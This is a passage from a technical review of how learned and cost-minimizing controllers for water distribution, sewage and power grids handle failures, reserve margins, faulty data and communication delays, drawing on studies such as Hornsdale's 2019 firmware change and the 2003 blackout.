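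*Neuro-Symbolic Pump Scheduling for Safe and Cost-efficient Water Distribution Networks* (Islam, Yao and colleagues) uses hand-written rules to supervise a learned pump scheduler and override it when necessary. In a one-week simulation of the D-Town network, the scheduler alone kept the tanks between 20 and 80 per cent full for 76 per cent of the time. Adding the rules raised this to 85 per cent, but also raised the average cost score by 30 per cent, from 0.168 to 0.218. The score is normalized, so the actual bill might not rise by the same proportion.

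One tank did worse under supervision, falling from 98 to 83 per cent. It shares its pumps with another tank, and the rules are based only on that other tank. Islam and colleagues leave stress scenarios for later work, so it is not yet known how well the rules would work when a pump fails. Since they already leave out one tank in normal operation, they may well miss more when the flows change.

The largest reported energy saving comes with a warning about low pressure. *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model to forecast demand from descriptions of local events, such as a sports match, and a neural network to set pumps and valves based on the forecast. The test network was Net3, a benchmark with 92 demand nodes that comes with EPANET, a widely used hydraulic simulator. The pressure limits were 20 and 100 pounds per square inch (psi).

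| Controller | Energy, MWh per hour | Pressure above the maximum | Pressure below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPANET's built-in rules | 30.01 | 93.49% | 3.09% |
| Neural network alone | 2.96 | 19.56% | 17.73% |
| Neural network with six-hour forecasts | 0.85 | 7.57% | 14.95% |

The built-in rules were a weak baseline because they exceeded the maximum pressure nearly all the time, and the 97 per cent energy saving mostly reflects how badly they suited these limits. The best learned version fell below the minimum pressure almost five times as often as the rules did, although Wen and colleagues describe their results as superior in keeping pressure reliable. A fire or a burst main lowers pressure further, and a network already below 20 psi has no margin for that drop.

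### Tests with burst pipes and failed pumps

*Deep reinforcement learning for pressure optimization* is a case study of pressure control on a network in Abu Dhabi, done partly to prevent pipe failures. But lower pressure leaves less margin when something breaks.

In *DRL-EPANET*, Belfadil, Modesto and Martin H. (2022) included random pipe breaks in a simulated pressure-control problem with more than a million possible actions at each step. Their algorithm chooses a setting for each device separately, which keeps the problem's size manageable. A later journal article on the same framework, *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Water Distribution Systems with Large Action Spaces*, used models of ten real networks, nine of them run by Aigües de Barcelona. Mean pressure improved by up to 26 per cent over reference solutions.

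This is one of the few published tests of a learned water controller with broken equipment, and the result is encouraging. But 26 per cent is the best case, and mean pressure can improve while a few streets near a break have no water. The article also lists contamination and component failures among the situations the framework can handle. A utility would find a table of unserved customers for each kind of failure more useful.

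In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks*, a doctoral thesis from Aalborg University, Ledesma (2022) let a reinforcement learning controller learn in real time on a small physical network he had built with pumps, pipes and an elevated tank. In earlier tests without protection, the controller repeatedly crossed the tank's level limits before it found a good policy. Ledesma then added a separate safety filter that predicts the tank level one step ahead and replaces any action that would take it out of bounds.

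The filter combined a rough model of the tank with a statistical correction learned during operation. It intervened often for about the first three hours because its predictions were uncertain. The controller's policy settled after about eight hours, and from then on the tank stayed within its limits. The filter also intervened when too little of the tank's water was being replaced each day, which made water age an enforced limit instead of another penalty in the reward.

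The design relies on the pumps being strong enough to correct a bad trend within one step. If a pump failed, the filter would signal for more pumping, but the level would keep falling. A utility could address this by applying the power grid's N-1 rule and calculating the filter's lower limit as if the largest pump were already out of service. The tank would then have to stay fuller, which would reduce the saving.

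*DeePC Sensitivity for Pressure Control with Pressure-Reducing Valves (PRVs) in Water Networks* (Davda and Ostfeld, 2026) tests changes in water supply rather than a component failure. Its controller plans valve settings from recordings of earlier settings and the pressures that followed, without a hydraulic model. On a model of the network in Modena, the controller missed its target of 28 m (the height of water that the pressure would support) by 2.19 m on average. Raising the water level in all the reservoirs by about 30 m reduced the error to 0.49 m. Tracking got worse when the level was lowered, and if the level is low enough, no valve setting can reach the target.

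Losing a source pump would have a similar effect, but these tests don't show how the controller would handle the first hours after the loss. For each new reservoir level, Davda and Ostfeld collected new recordings for relearning while the valves moved at random. In the standard set-up, these recordings covered 600 one-hour steps, or 25 days. Few operators would accept random valve movements during an emergency.

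*Compound Environmental Operating Stress and Cyber-Induced Pump Disruption in Water Distribution Networks* (Dursunoglu and Dursunoglu, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of pump failure, though it does not involve a learned controller. The study forced pumps to stop for 4 or 12 hours in two simulated networks: Net1, which has one pump and one tank, and Net3, which has two pumps and three tanks. It varied demand, the water level at the source and the hour at which the outage began.

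A four-hour pump outage left no demand unmet in either network. A twelve-hour outage left an average of 405 m³ unmet in Net1, about 3.4 per cent of demand over the 48 hours simulated, and none in Net3. Together, cutting demand by 8 per cent and halving the outage eliminated the shortfall in Net1. Stored water clearly covered the shorter outage, but the networks differ in too many ways to attribute Net3's better result in the longer one to its extra tanks alone.

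Pressure took longer to recover than supply. In only 103 of 192 cases did pressures return to within 0.5 m of their normal course and stay there until the end of the simulation. In 65 cases they returned to that range and then left it again, because an outage changes the tank levels, which changes when the pumps next start. After a long outage, a learned scheduler would also have to work with low tanks at hours when they are normally full, and its training may have included few such states.

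Dursunoglu and Dursunoglu also describe a mistake that others could easily repeat. In early versions of their simulation, the network's ordinary rule for a low tank switched the "failed" pump back on. They fixed this and then checked in every case that the pump stayed off and moved no water. Without such a check, a developer who tests a learned controller against pump failure may be running the test with a working pump.

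Other attempts are scattered. *Ripple-Type Control for Enhancing Resilience of Networked Physical Systems* (2021) tested a hand-designed scheme on a ten-node network after a pump failure had cut off one of its two reservoirs. *Markov Decision Process Approximation Methods for Water Distribution Network Inspection and Maintenance* (2026) cites a 2021 master's thesis by Salaorni on RL control of a network under cyber-attack. The field lacks a shared set of tests that compares a learned scheduler, a rule and an optimizer on the same pump failure, closed valve, fire and blackout, with each starting from the tank levels its own earlier control produced.

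### When the grid fails

A power cut can be worse than a broken pump, because it stops every electric pump in the area, including the spares. In the North American blackout of August 2003, Cleveland's main pumping stations lost power and parts of the city lost water. Officials there and in Detroit told residents to boil their tap water.

In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas led to days of power cuts. Treatment works and pumping stations lost electricity while frozen pipes burst and drained the networks. At the peak, more than 14 million people were under notices to boil their water. Tanks lost inflow just as leaks increased outflow, so a reserve sized for normal demand would have run out early.

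A tariff-saving schedule adds to this exposure because electricity tends to be expensive when the grid is under strain, and the schedule leaves the tanks lowest at the end of those hours. A utility can respond by raising the minimum tank level when forecasters expect a storm or the grid operator issues a warning. In an optimizer, this means changing one number, but Islam and colleagues note that even a small change in the safety requirements can mean retraining a learned scheduler. Developers could avoid retraining by making the minimum level one of the scheduler's inputs and varying it during training, or by leaving it to a separate rule.

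Diesel generators can keep pumping stations running until the fuel runs out. Elevated tanks need no fuel, but Ledesma reports that some utilities have closed ageing ones and now rely on smart pumping systems. Closing a tank may save on upkeep, but it removes the hours of supply the tank provides when the pumps have no power. He adds that buildings of six or more storeys in New York must have their own rooftop tank.

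Grid software also affects water supply. The restoration policies that Jacob and colleagues trained weight every kilowatt equally, so they don't prioritize a pumping station over a shopping centre. Once power returns, a pump scheduler may start all the pumps together if every tank is low. The grid operator would prefer them to start in stages, so either the scheduler or the grid software needs to include that limit.

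### Sewers and sewage works

A sewer network's reserve is its empty storage space. Many older cities carry sewage and rainwater in the same pipes, and in a storm the flow can exceed the treatment works' capacity. If the tunnels and tanks that hold back the excess fill up, the mixture overflows into a river. A gate stuck shut can flood streets upstream, and a gate stuck open leaves the storage behind it unused. A pumping station that loses power may overflow within hours, because sewage keeps arriving. Keeping the storage empty before a storm means running pumps that a cost-saving schedule might leave off until electricity is cheaper.

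In a wastewater treatment plant, the blowers that supply air to the bacteria often use the most electricity, so a controller can save energy by supplying only as much air as the bacteria need at the moment. Donâncio and colleagues cite an earlier project that applied deep reinforcement learning to a real wastewater plant with variable electricity prices.

If a blower fails, water keeps flowing through the treatment works, but more ammonia, which is toxic to fish, passes into the river. If a controller had already cut the air supply to the minimum, the tanks hold less oxygen when the blower fails. Operators can usually avoid lasting damage by restoring the air within an hour or two. After a day or more without air, the bacteria begin to die, and the works may need weeks to recover.

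## How cutting cost can use up the margin for failures

A grid dispatch can save money by using up the reserve for failures, much as a pump schedule does by draining a tank when electricity is expensive. Spare line capacity and standby generation cost money every hour and help only when something fails. An optimizer that counts these costs accurately but omits or undercounts failures will tend to cut the margin.

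### Putting a price on security

One way to decide how much margin to keep is to treat an outage as a cost. The operator chooses the dispatch u with the lowest value of

C(u) + p · E(u) · V

where C is the operating cost for the hour, p is the probability of a failure in that hour, E is the unserved energy if it happens, and V is the value of lost load, meaning what a megawatt-hour is worth to customers who don't get it. With several possible failures, each adds its own term.

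Under the N-1 rule, the operator instead minimizes only C(u), subject to a fixed security requirement. The rule doesn't take p or V into account, so it requires the same precaution on a calm day as in a storm.

Suppose two lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, connect a 150 MW load to a plant that charges $20 per MWh. A plant near the load charges $60.

| Dispatch | Imported | Local | Cost per hour | If one line trips |
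|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 150 MW | 0 MW | $3,000 | The other line is loaded to 150 per cent and trips too |
| Secure | 100 MW | 50 MW | $5,000 | The other line carries all 100 MW |

Security costs $2,000 an hour. If a trip under the cheapest dispatch blacks out the whole load for two hours, customers lose 300 MWh. At $10,000 per MWh, that is a loss of $3 million. Security therefore saves money on average only if p, the probability of a trip in a given hour, exceeds 2,000/3,000,000, or about one trip every 1,500 hours (six a year).

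Real lines may well be more reliable than that. If each fails once in 10,000 hours, one of the pair trips about once in 5,000 hours, and the expected outage cost is $600 an hour. Importing everything then costs $3,600 on average, still well below $5,000. A controller trained to minimize average cost will drop security, which correctly solves the problem its designers set.

The answer depends heavily on V and p. ABN AMRO's *Dutch balancing challenge in the renewable era* estimates V at €68,887 per MWh for the Netherlands. With that figure in dollars, the secure dispatch would be worth its cost even if trips happened only about once in 10,000 hours. It would also be worth its cost at $10,000 per MWh during a storm that made trips ten times as likely. A controller trained with a constant failure rate and given no weather data can't distinguish stormy hours from calm ones.

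### Limiting the worst case

Many operators would refuse to risk a city-wide blackout even if taking that risk lowered the average cost. *Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems* (Karangelos, Panciatici and Wehenkel, 2016) therefore adds a condition to the cost formula that the probability of an outage costing more than a chosen maximum must stay below a small number ε.

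Karangelos and colleagues studied a three-node grid with 100 MW of demand. The ordinary N-1 dispatch cost €2,325 an hour and relied on redispatch after a failure. They assumed that this redispatch would fail one time in five, in which case customers could lose up to 87.5 MW. Limiting the damage to a third of the greatest possible loss raised the dispatch cost to €2,650 an hour.

Average savings can't justify the extra €325, because the expected outage cost was originally only €14.70. Karangelos and colleagues report that the safer dispatch lowered it to €9.30, but the individual losses and probabilities they list add up to about €17. The safer dispatch moved output to the plant that fails most often, so small outages became more costly on average, while the worst outage became much smaller. The researchers also chose an arbitrary value of lost load, just €300 per MWh, so the example is better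 evidence of how the method works than of how much security is worth.

Researchers have proposed probabilistic rules since the 1970s. Karangelos and colleagues attribute the continued use of N-1 to poor failure data, heavy computation, disagreement over who should pay, and the difficulty of showing that a change would benefit society. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025) notes that European rules require transmission operators to develop a probabilistic approach by 2027.

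### Security-constrained optimization

Security-constrained OPF comes in two main forms. The preventive form requires a dispatch that is already safe when the line trips, which costs $5,000 an hour in the two-line example. The corrective form allows a short overload while generators change their output.

*Risk-Sensitive Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (Madavan, Dahlin and colleagues, 2025) uses line ratings of this kind. In its tests, a line may carry up to 170 per cent of its normal limit for five minutes and 120 per cent for fifteen. Under these ratings, the surviving line in the example could carry 150 MW for a few minutes. The local plant would have to supply 30 MW within five minutes and 50 MW soon afterwards. If keeping 50 MW on standby cost $5 per MW each hour, the total would be $3,250, much less than the cost of the preventive dispatch. But the plant must respond on time,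 and the line's protection relays must tolerate the overload.

Solving these problems takes considerable computation. For a 200-bus network, Madavan and colleagues count 589 constraints in an ordinary dispatch problem, 120,639 in the preventive version and 386,954 in the corrective one. Their own version is slightly larger still, but splitting it into a main problem and a small one for each contingency made it about three to four times as fast to solve.

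Their version also includes conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst share of cases. For a confidence level α, it is

CVaR = min over z of { z + average of max(loss − z, 0) / (1 − α) }

This is the ordinary average when α = 0 and the average of the worst tenth of cases when α = 0.9, and it approaches the single worst case as α approaches 1. In the two-line example, a trip is much rarer than one hour in ten, so using α = 0.9 gives the expected outage cost ten times the weight. Security is then worth its cost if trips happen more often than once in 15,000 hours.

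Madavan and colleagues tested the method on a 24-bus grid with α = 0.6. They varied the assumed failure probability of one line and compared the results with a dispatch that ignored the possibility that the line could fail.

| Assumed probability of failure | Generation cost | Largest load shed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01% higher | 59% lower |
| 0.01 | 6.8% higher | 70% lower |

The first improvement cost almost nothing, but the second was expensive. The costs exclude payments for reserve, so the first improvement may have cost more than reported. Even so, the result suggests that leaving a failure out of the optimization entirely can greatly reduce security while saving very little money.

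### Training a controller on rare failures

Developers can also use CVaR when training a learned controller. *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to losses from load shedding in a group of microgrids. Khojaste, Pearce and colleagues (2026) use CVaR for grid planning and operation in *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, with exact solution methods rather than trial and error.

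Risk-weighted training raises operating costs and is harder to carry out. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that the risk measures used often need specialized algorithms because they break the linear structure that standard methods rely on. Examples of trips are also scarce. If trips come once in 5,000 hours, a simulation of 10,000 hours contains two on average, and about one in seven contains none. CVaR with a high α makes this scarcity worse because training then relies mainly on the few worst runs.

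Oversampling addresses the shortage by making failures more common in training. Suppose developers simulate trips once in 50 hours instead of once in 5,000. Without a correction, the controller will behave as though the real grid tripped that often and spend money on security all the time. The usual correction divides the weight of each failure by 100, which restores the true average but also leads the controller to import everything again. Oversampling can therefore teach a controller how to respond to a trip, but it makes the controller more cautious only if the developers leave the exaggerated risk in place. L2RPN does leave it in place, since its attacks are frequent and the score counts their full cost.

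A hard reserve limit is easier to understand. The utility could forbid imports above 100 MW, whatever the controller predicts. This costs $2,000 every hour, including calm ones, and the limit may be wrong for the conditions. Madavan and colleagues point out that reserves set as a fixed percentage of expected load, a method they attribute to CAISO, can be too large or too small.

To protect the margin, the limit also has to cover the flows that would follow a line trip. Marchesini and colleagues define two sets of safety constraints in RL2Grid, one for unmet demand and islands and the other for overloaded lines. These are sensible measures of failure, but a controller that imported all 150 MW would violate neither until a line tripped.

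### Reserve that Hornsdale could not deliver

A hard limit on reserve helps only if the reserve works. In 2019, the Hornsdale battery in South Australia, then rated at 100 MW, earned money for standing ready to inject or absorb power within seconds of a sudden change in frequency, but it could no longer fully provide that service. Its owner, Neoen, had contracted Tesla to help operate and maintain it.

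CommBar Matters' *HPR penalised $900,000 for contraventions relating to provision of back-up services* traces the problem to a firmware update by Tesla on 23 July 2019. The update changed the battery's droop, which sets how strongly it responds to frequency, from 1.7 to 3.7 per cent. The response in megawatts is roughly

capacity × (frequency deviation / 50 Hz) / droop

A higher droop therefore means a weaker response. Hornsdale had to provide 41 MW at 49.5 Hz. If the battery ignored the first 0.15 Hz of deviation, the width of Australia's normal operating band, the formula gives 41 MW before the update and about 19 MW after it.

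The shortfall came to light after the Kogan Creek coal plant in Queensland tripped on 9 October. *Review of NEM Load Relief* (2019), by the Australian market operator AEMO, records a loss of 735 MW and a frequency deviation of 0.45 Hz. The Hornsdale battery responded with less power than promised. Tesla corrected the setting on 14 November. The company behind the battery had received A$6.4 million for the service over those 16 weeks and repaid A$3.4 million. The Federal Court also imposed a A$900,000 penalty in 2022, according to the Australian energy regulator (AER). The judge counted the company's inadequate performance monitoring against it. In Energy-Storage.news's *Hornsdale Power Reserve issued with penalty for failure to deliver contingency services* (2022), Neoen's Australian managing director said the regulator had acknowledged that there was no actual loss or damage.

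None of these accounts attributes the failure to automated optimization, though it may have been running at the time. Electrek (2020) quotes Tesla as saying that its bidding program, Autobidder, was operating at Hornsdale, and adds that the program had apparently been in use for a few years. If Autobidder placed the 2019 offers, it kept selling 41 MW because nobody had updated its record of the battery's capability. A security-constrained optimizer would make the same mistake if it counted registered reserve without checking how the equipment actually responds.

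### Many optimizers acting together

The N-1 rule covers the loss of one battery to a faulty update, but it may not cover the loss of many batteries to the same update. Suppose a grid has ten batteries, and each is unavailable 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, three or more are out together for about one hour in 8,800. If all ten share a software fault that is active 1 per cent of the time, the grid loses all of them for one hour in 100. The average available reserve is the same in both cases, so a planner who looks only at the average will miss the difference.

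In Australia, automated systems now make the vast majority of changes to bids from batteries and renewable plants, according to AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services* (2026). Neoen's *Updates to the AER's Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026) warns that market outcomes could suffer if a large enough share of plants relied on the same outside software without suitable separation. Neoen depends on automated bidding and considers it essential, so it has little reason to exaggerate this risk. Tesla (2026), which sells such software, replies that owners set the limits and priorities and that the software can't coordinate with others without human input.

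Batteries can all charge or discharge at the same time without coordinating. In *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues (2026) simulated Belgian batteries that all respond to one published price. When the grid is short of power, the price rises and the batteries discharge. The price reaches them about two minutes late, so they may keep discharging after the shortage has ended. The grid operator then has to pay for reserves to remove the surplus, and the price drops.

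Using market data from 2023, Bruninx and colleagues found that 200 MW of these batteries cut balancing costs by about 12.5 per cent. The benefit shrank as more batteries were added, and at 450 MW and above, costs were higher than with no batteries. Owners still made a profit at 450 MW, so they had no financial reason to stop. The swings also largely cancelled out over the 15-minute periods used for settling payments, so much of the problem would not show up in settlement data. The simulated batteries followed simple price thresholds and learned nothing, so herd behaviour doesn't require machine learning.

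*aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators*, from Delft University of Technology, reports a similar problem in the Netherlands, where simultaneous trading by home batteries led to oscillations and to many quarter-hours in which the system swung between shortage and surplus. Reserves used to correct such swings may be unavailable when a generator trips.

### When optimization adds margin

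The Belgian result also supports the opposite case, since the first 200 MW of batteries made balancing cheaper. In *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information*, Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026) argue that price signals can bring in flexible equipment that could not join the formal reserve markets, often before the operator has to use expensive reserves. They regard clear and stable prices as a precondition for this.

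Two studies of slower markets suggest that crowding is less of a problem when prices respond to demand. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) simulated electric cars that charge when wholesale power is cheap. With prices fixed in advance, cars in half of households raised the local grid's peak by 260 per cent. When the extra charging could push prices up, the peak rose by 5 per cent. In *The overlooked price feedback* (2026), when prices responded to home batteries, national net load was flatter than with no batteries.

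These findings and the Belgian ones can both be true, because prices in the two optimistic models settle after accounting for everyone's response, whereas the Belgian batteries respond to an outdated price. The car study also found larger peaks where many electric cars share one local grid or charge at high power, and the equipment that fails in those places is local.

Better optimization can create margin on transmission lines too, for example through switching strategies like TenneT's that relieve congested lines. Suppose such a strategy let the two-line grid import 110 MW securely instead of 100. The utility could keep importing 100 MW and have 10 MW of margin for a failure worse than the one it planned for. Or it could import the extra 10 MW and save $400 an hour with the same N-1 security. An optimizer that minimizes cost will import the extra 10 MW unless the utility tightens the limit.

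## Wrong data, lost communications and conditions not seen in training

Reserve capacity helps only if operators or control software have correct information about whether it is still available. In the two-line example, importing 100 MW is secure while both lines work. If one line trips but the control system still shows both working, nothing prompts a controller to raise the local plant's output, and losing the second line cuts off two-thirds of the supply. A similar failure happened on a far larger scale in Ohio in 2003.

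### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The August 2003 blackout hit an area of the United States and Ontario with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. MISO, the regional reliability coordinator, was responsible for warning FirstEnergy about dangers. No learned controller was involved, and the programs that failed were a conventional state estimator and conventional alarm software.

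| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator stops giving usable results because its model shows a disconnected line as in service |
| 13:07 | An analyst has fixed the error but forgets to turn the automatic five-minute runs back on |
| 14:02 | The Stuart–Atlanta line trips in southern Ohio, and its new status does not reach the estimator |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls at about this time |
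| 14:41 | The server running the alarms fails, and a backup takes over the stalled program |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | The first of three 345 kV lines touches a tree and trips |
| 15:32 | The second line trips |
| 15:41 | The third line trips; MISO's contingency analysis works again |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line trips and the uncontrolled cascade begins |

MISO's estimator could fit the measurements only if its model showed correctly which lines were in service, so it found no good fit while a tripped line was still in the model. Losing the Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant effect on flows in FirstEnergy's area, but it disabled the estimator, whose results the contingency analysis needed. After 15:05 FirstEnergy's grid no longer met the N-1 rule, and neither MISO nor FirstEnergy had a calculation that showed this.

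At FirstEnergy, SCADA kept collecting mostly valid measurements and passing them to neighbouring organizations. But the operators relied on alarms to notice changes, and nothing warned them that the alarm program had stopped. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, with a flat line at the last recorded value. When a neighbouring utility called about a line trip, an operator dismissed the report because his own system showed nothing. Technical staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and its start-up checks looked normal, but the alarm program was still frozen. By about 15:46, only disconnecting at least 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and even that may have been too late.

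A learned controller connected to FirstEnergy's SCADA data might have detected the trips that the operators missed. One that took its inputs from MISO's estimator would have had little usable data. The first two lines to trip were also loaded to only 44 and 88 per cent of their ratings when they hit overgrown trees. Controllers like the ones in L2RPN typically act only when a line reaches 90 per cent of its rating, so based on those loadings alone, one would have done nothing before either trip.

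### From sensor to pump

The water tank in the earlier example has a 40 m² floor. Its pump delivers 100 m³ an hour, and customers draw 50 m³ an hour. A learned controller reads the level, chooses whether to pump and sends a command, and each of these steps can fail.

*Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) simulates several sensor faults: excessive noise, an offset, slow drift, and a loss of power that makes the reading drop to zero. Sensors can also stick at one value. If the tank's level reading sticks at 5 m, the controller may leave the pump off because the tank seems well filled. The real level then falls by 1.25 m an hour, and the tank is empty in four hours. If the reading drops to zero instead, the controller may pump until the tank overflows.

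A false zero reading is usually worse than a missing one. *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* (2025) distinguishes between missing measurements, which give a grid's state estimator less information, and zeros recorded by failed remote units, which give it wrong information.

The control system may then combine good readings with an out-of-date network model, as MISO did. In a water network, if a repair crew closes a valve and forgets to record it, a scheduler may plan to send water through the blocked pipe.

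Communication delays hardly affect a water tank but greatly affect a controller that damps oscillations. *Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Adaptive State-Feedback Control for Inter-Area Oscillation Damping with Continuous Eigenvalue Configurations* (2023) gives typical delays ranging from 100 milliseconds over fibre-optic cable to 700 milliseconds by satellite. The first Iberian oscillation ran at 0.63 Hz, so each full swing took about 1.6 seconds. A damping command that arrives 0.8 seconds late is off by half a swing and pushes the wrong way. For the slower 0.2 Hz oscillation, the same delay is only a sixth of a swing.

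A pump may never receive a command, or may receive it and fail to start. The controller can detect either failure only by checking whether flow or level changes afterwards.

A policy also picks up the errors of the simulator it was trained in. If the simulated pump delivers 100 m³ an hour and the worn real one delivers 85, two hours of cheap-rate pumping leave the tank 30 m³ short, or 0.75 m lower than planned. Marchesini and colleagues consider more realistic grid simulators necessary before deployment.

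### Tests with wrong models and new outages

Shi and colleagues tested how errors in a grid model affect voltage control. They trained RL controllers on a 200-bus grid with errors in its line impedances, which help determine how voltage changes along each line. They then tested the controllers on the grid with the correct impedances. In the hardest version, every line's impedance was wrong by a random amount of up to 20 per cent. The controllers still generally corrected the voltages in a single step, but the errors could make them worse at minimizing power losses.

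Shi and colleagues also trained a controller on a model of the New England grid with 20 selected contingencies, each the loss of one or two elements. In 5,000 test cases covering ten new contingencies, the controller removed every voltage violation in one step. This is good evidence that a trained controller can cope with some outages it has not met in training. But the voltage readings were always correct, so the controller could respond to the grid's actual state despite any errors in its training model. The researchers also chose the new contingencies themselves and did not compare the controller with conventional voltage control on the same cases.

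The closest test with pumps comes from pumped storage, where a power plant stores electricity by moving water uphill. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a learned controller with a conventional one when the model of wear is up to 30 per cent too optimistic or pessimistic. Without retraining, the learned controller's wear score rose by at most 12.7 per cent under stressed conditions, compared with 19.7 per cent for the conventional one. As in the voltage study, the error was in the model, not the sensors. A model of a water supply network can also be wrong in many more places.

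*Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning* (2023) transferred a control policy from simulation to real water tanks in a laboratory. The researchers trained the policy on a collection of slightly different models so that it could not depend on the details of any one. They also gave it a running total of past errors, which industrial controllers have long used to remove a persistent offset. They stress that they do not recommend reinforcement learning for such tanks, and that they meant the additions to make it at least comparable to standard feedback control.

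### Tests with missing and wrong measurements

Losing measurements can do far more damage. In *A Graph Policy Network Approach for Volt-Var Control in Power Distribution Systems*, Lee, Sarkar and Wang (2021) trained controllers to keep voltages in range by adjusting regulators, capacitors and batteries, then replaced a share of the voltage readings with zeros. They compared an ordinary neural network, which takes all readings as one list, with a graph neural network, the type Jacob and colleagues used for restoration.

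| Test grid | Ordinary network, 25% missing | Ordinary network, 75% missing | Graph network, 25% missing | Graph network, 75% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 buses | −25% | −154% | −7% | −45% |
| 34 buses | −17% | −167% | −5% | −47% |
| 123 buses | −38% | −272% | −2% | −12% |
| 8,500 nodes | −14% | −86% | −5% | −5% |

The figures are changes in reward, which consists entirely of penalties, so a fall of 272 per cent means penalties almost four times as large. The penalties combine voltage violations, power losses and frequent switching, so the table does not show how many customers would have had bad voltage.

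Random noise did less harm, with the ordinary network losing at most 63 per cent. The graph network usually lost less because neighbouring readings could partly replace missing ones. On the largest grid, it lost about 5 per cent whether a quarter or three-quarters of the readings were missing, so it may have made little use of individual readings. It also took longer to train on that grid.

The ordinary network's worst results look largely preventable. A zero voltage reading on a live feeder is easy to recognize, and a program could replace it with an estimate before the policy used it. Controllers designed for sparse measurements also do better. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control* (2024), performance declined only slightly as the researchers measured fewer buses. But their controller was prepared for the missing measurements, whereas a failed link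 removes readings that a policy has learned to use.

Errors can also cause needless switching. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, simulated SCADA failures on a 14-bus grid. At each five-minute step, their program corrupted a further reading with a set probability, and each error lasted half an hour on average. At a probability of 20 per cent, about one reading was wrong at any time. The trained switching controller kept the grid running for about 95 per cent as long as with correct data, but it took more actions to earn the same reward. When an error changed its choice, the new action had almost nothing in common with the original. The researchers also tested two kinds of deliberate manipulation. Small changes to the data at every step left survival time above 90 per cent of normal. A second program, trained to find the most damaging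 errors and moments, cut it to below 30 per cent, so tests with random errors give little assurance against a capable attacker.

Language models have similar difficulties restoring service after a fault. *FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) tested five small open models on 800 simulated cases. It measured regret, which is 0 for the best plan found by a search with full information and 1 for a result no better than doing nothing.

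| Controller | Clean reports | Noisy reports | Fewest readings, most errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.060 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.065 | 0.138 | 0.158 |

With noisy reports, an idealized version of conventional fault isolation scored 0.054, better than any of the language models. These scores are averages, and the models' results varied widely between runs. At least half of each model's runs matched the best plan, but the worst 5 per cent did little or no better than taking no action. In the "stale" setting, the readings were labelled as up to 45 minutes old but came from the current state of the grid, so the test did not show what happens when a model acts on old data.

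### What late and lost messages do

The learned damping controller in the 2023 study worked about as well with delays of 350 and 800 milliseconds as with no delay. Kwon, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-aware Wide-Area Damping Control using Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller to limit how badly it performs in the worst case under delay. On a simulated 68-bus grid, it beat conventional delay-compensation methods when those methods had estimated the delay wrongly.

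Irregular delays may be harder to handle than fixed ones. *Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding* (2025) reports results for a standard RL method on general control tasks unrelated to utilities. The method lost 35 to 45 per cent of its reward under fixed delays and 80 per cent under random delays based on 5G measurements.

Communication delays can also disrupt conventional controllers. *Experimental Characterisation of Distributed Reactive Power Sharing under Communication-Induced Stress* (2026) reports a laboratory test of linked inverters in which control worked with delays of up to 90 milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds, the most aggressive setting left lasting errors and large voltage deviations. Losing 3 per cent of messages made no noticeable difference because the controller kept using the previous value. Engineers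 can calculate how much delay a conventional linear controller will tolerate, but *CALF* (2026) points out that no similar guarantee exists for deep RL policies.

A controller can reasonably hold the last value during a brief gap in data, but over a longer gap this produces the same flat line as on FirstEnergy's charts. Time stamps and sequence numbers let the controller recognize an old or out-of-order message, and a utility can set a maximum age after which the controller must stop using it. That limit should probably be stricter for measurements than for commands. *A Hybrid Optimization and Deep Learning Algorithm for Cyber-resilient DER Control* (2023) found that late voltage readings hurt the control of small generators and batteries more than late commands did.

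Several controllers can also compensate for one another's failures. In *Consensus Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Control in Power Distribution Networks* (2020), each controller keeps a copy of the joint policy and substitutes historical averages for missing power readings. Failures that ended fairly soon had a negligible effect on performance.

### Checking readings against physics

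The simplest defence is to reject impossible values, such as a negative tank level. The next is to compare readings with one another. For each measurement i, a state estimator can calculate

rᵢ = |measured value − estimated value| / σᵢ

where σᵢ is the normal spread of the difference. A large rᵢ suggests that the measurement is wrong, as long as enough other measurements are right.

The estimate of the tank's level comes from the water balance. While the pump runs, the level should rise by 1.25 m an hour, so a stuck sensor is about 20 cm out after ten minutes. If inflow equals demand, the true level doesn't change and the water balance can't reveal that the sensor is stuck. Slow drift is harder to catch. A drift of 2 cm an hour makes the level reading wrong by nearly a metre after two days. In the water balance, it looks like an extra flow of 0.8 m³ an hour, which is less than a 1 per cent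 error in a flow meter reading 100 m³ an hour.

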